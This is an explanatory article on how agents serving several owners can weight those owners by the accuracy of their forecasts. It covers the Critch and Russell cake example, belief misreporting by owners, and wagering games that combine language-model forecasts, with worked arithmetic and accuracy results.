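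Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give the example of a robot that divides a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0, whatever its colour. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

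A robot with fixed weights can't do this, because the colour tells it nothing about how much either owner wants cake. Even if it uses the colour to break ties, at least one owner expects less than 27. An efficient robot multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to what the robot has observed. It then chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁(U₁) + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂(U₂).

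Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, and each owner's expected utility uses that owner's own beliefs. The proof starts from the fact that a Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the owners' expected utilities, as calculated before the robot observes anything. Each expected utility is an average over possible observations, weighted by that owner's probabilities. The robot can choose a separate action for each observation, so it maximises the sum by maximising each observation's part.

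If the starting weights are equal and the cake is red, Alice's and Bob's new weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. Giving the cake to Alice scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. If each owner were only 60% sure of the colour, giving a red cake to Alice would score 18, so the robot would split it. The robot settles a bet only when the owners disagree enough to make the bet worthwhile for them.

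Small disagreements can add up over many observations. If Alice assigns a probability of 0.6 to each of ten events that happen, and Bob assigns 0.4 to each, her weight ends up about 58 times his.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested this rule in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, using a simulated agent crossing a frozen lake. One owner wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeeded. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move failed 20% of the time. When moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successes in a row, which the second owner had given a probability of 0.17. When moves could fail, the agent's first move failed, and the first owner's weight dropped permanently to zero. Under this rule, an owner who assigns zero probability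 to an event can lose all influence over the agent if that event happens once.

### Keeping and gaming the contract

An owner who predicts badly may be tempted to end the cooperation. Desai and colleagues estimated how much reward each losing owner still expected as the agent moved. The estimate for the second owner stayed high until the agent turned away from goal 2, then fell sharply. The contract therefore needs some means of enforcement against such an owner after its bets are settled.

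Owners may also gain by lying about their beliefs, although one reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* thought that the rule eliminates cheating because owners benefit from giving the agent a model that predicts well. In the cake example, if Alice knows that Bob will report his beliefs honestly, she can claim to think red and green equally likely. When the cake is red, the weights are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.1, and she still gets all of it. When it is green, the ratio is 0.5 to 0.9, which is close enough for the robot to split it. Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 and Bob expects 0.9 × 20 = 18 by his own beliefs, whereas each expected 27 when both were honest. If Bob tells the same lie, the robot always splits the cake and both get 20.

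*Diverse Beliefs* (2010) reaches a similar conclusion about a simple market. If every agent may pretend to hold different beliefs, the resulting equilibrium never makes them all better off and can make them all worse off.

Pareto optimality also doesn't determine the starting weights. A policy that ignores Bob is Pareto-optimal, but he would never agree to it. Critch notes that a workable contract must give each party at least as much as it could get without an agreement. One reviewer found the rule impractical because owners may be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely. The same reviewer doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fairer outcome.

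Critch assumes that the owners have common knowledge of each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice knows that Bob has seen something she hasn't, she should try to learn it before she bets against him. AI agents should likewise find out whether a disagreement comes from different information before they base a contract on it. If one model gives a candidate a 0.62 chance of winning an election and another gives 0.55 because only one has read the latest polls, the model that hasn't read them would be better off paying for the polls than betting.

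### Wagers between language models

Rules for rewarding agents don't have to assume a common prior. In the general framework of *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026), agents need not share a prior with each other or with the designer. Luo and colleagues' wagering game doesn't need one either, because honest forecasting is a dominant strategy.

Luo and colleagues describe an equilibrium for each of their two extreme cases. In the first, copies of a model share a common prior but see different documents, and they reach a Bayesian Nash equilibrium by forecasting honestly and choosing their best wagers. In the second, different models see only the question, and the same strategy is a Nash equilibrium in which each model judges its payout by its own beliefs. The formula for the best wager is the same in both cases, but a copy may bet heavily because it has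 the useful document, while a different model may do so merely because it is sure that the others are wrong.

Suppose two models give an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and each is given the other's forecast. A model's score is 1 minus its squared error, and the charge per unit wagered is half the wager. Under each model's own forecast, its expected score is (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64 higher than the other's, so each wagers 0.64, for an expected payout after the charge of 0.64 × (0.64 − 0.32) = 0.20. If the event happens, the first model gains 0.31, the second loses 0.72, and the operator keeps the difference. In other cases the operator can lose money, but under these rules it never loses more than 0.5 per question, however many models take part.

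A third model could profit from this disagreement without knowing anything about the event. In one version of the game, the baseline is the average of the other models' scores, weighted by their wagers. That average is 0.59 whether or not the event happens, while a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.75. With a small enough wager, the third model is certain to gain. Luo and colleagues' second version removes this opportunity by scoring the average of the others' forecasts instead.

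The models can learn good wagers without knowing one another's beliefs in advance. After each question, a model can use its own wager and payout to calculate how far it beat the baseline, and therefore what it should have wagered. Luo and colleagues used this feedback to train a small network for each model, leaving the model's forecasts unchanged. They then weighted the forecasts by the wagers and compared the accuracy with that of two alternatives, equal weights and a central system trained on the internal states of all the models.

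| Setting | Equal weights | Wagers | Central system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four copies, one with a relevant abstract** | 71.7% | 87.0% | 87.8% |
| **Four different models, medical exam questions** | 76.5% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| **Four different models, general questions (MMLU)** | 85.2% | 86.8% | 87.1% |
| **Four different models, one with a relevant abstract** | 76.5% | 82.1% | 84.8% |

The largest improvement over equal weights came from the copies, which differed only in information. A copy was right 87.6% of the time with the abstract and 63.1% without it, so the wagers were needed mainly to identify the copy that had it. Combining different models helped less. The wager-weighted answers were 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the best single model on the medical exam questions, but slightly less accurate on MMLU.

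The learned wagers also reflected more than confidence. In a synthetic forecasting test, the evidence often made the correct forecast less certain. With four copies, weighting each forecast by its confidence gave a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.61 from the correct answer, worse than the 0.26 from equal weights. The learned wagers reduced it to 0.02, because the copy with the evidence learned to bet more, including when its forecast was close to even.

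A model can always wager nothing, so its expected payout should never be negative. Yet all four models lost money on average on MMLU, though only two of the losses were statistically significant. On the medical exam questions, two models made money and two lost money. Gemma 2, a general-purpose model whose confidence poorly predicted its accuracy, lost the most. Calibrating its forecasts cut its average loss by about half.
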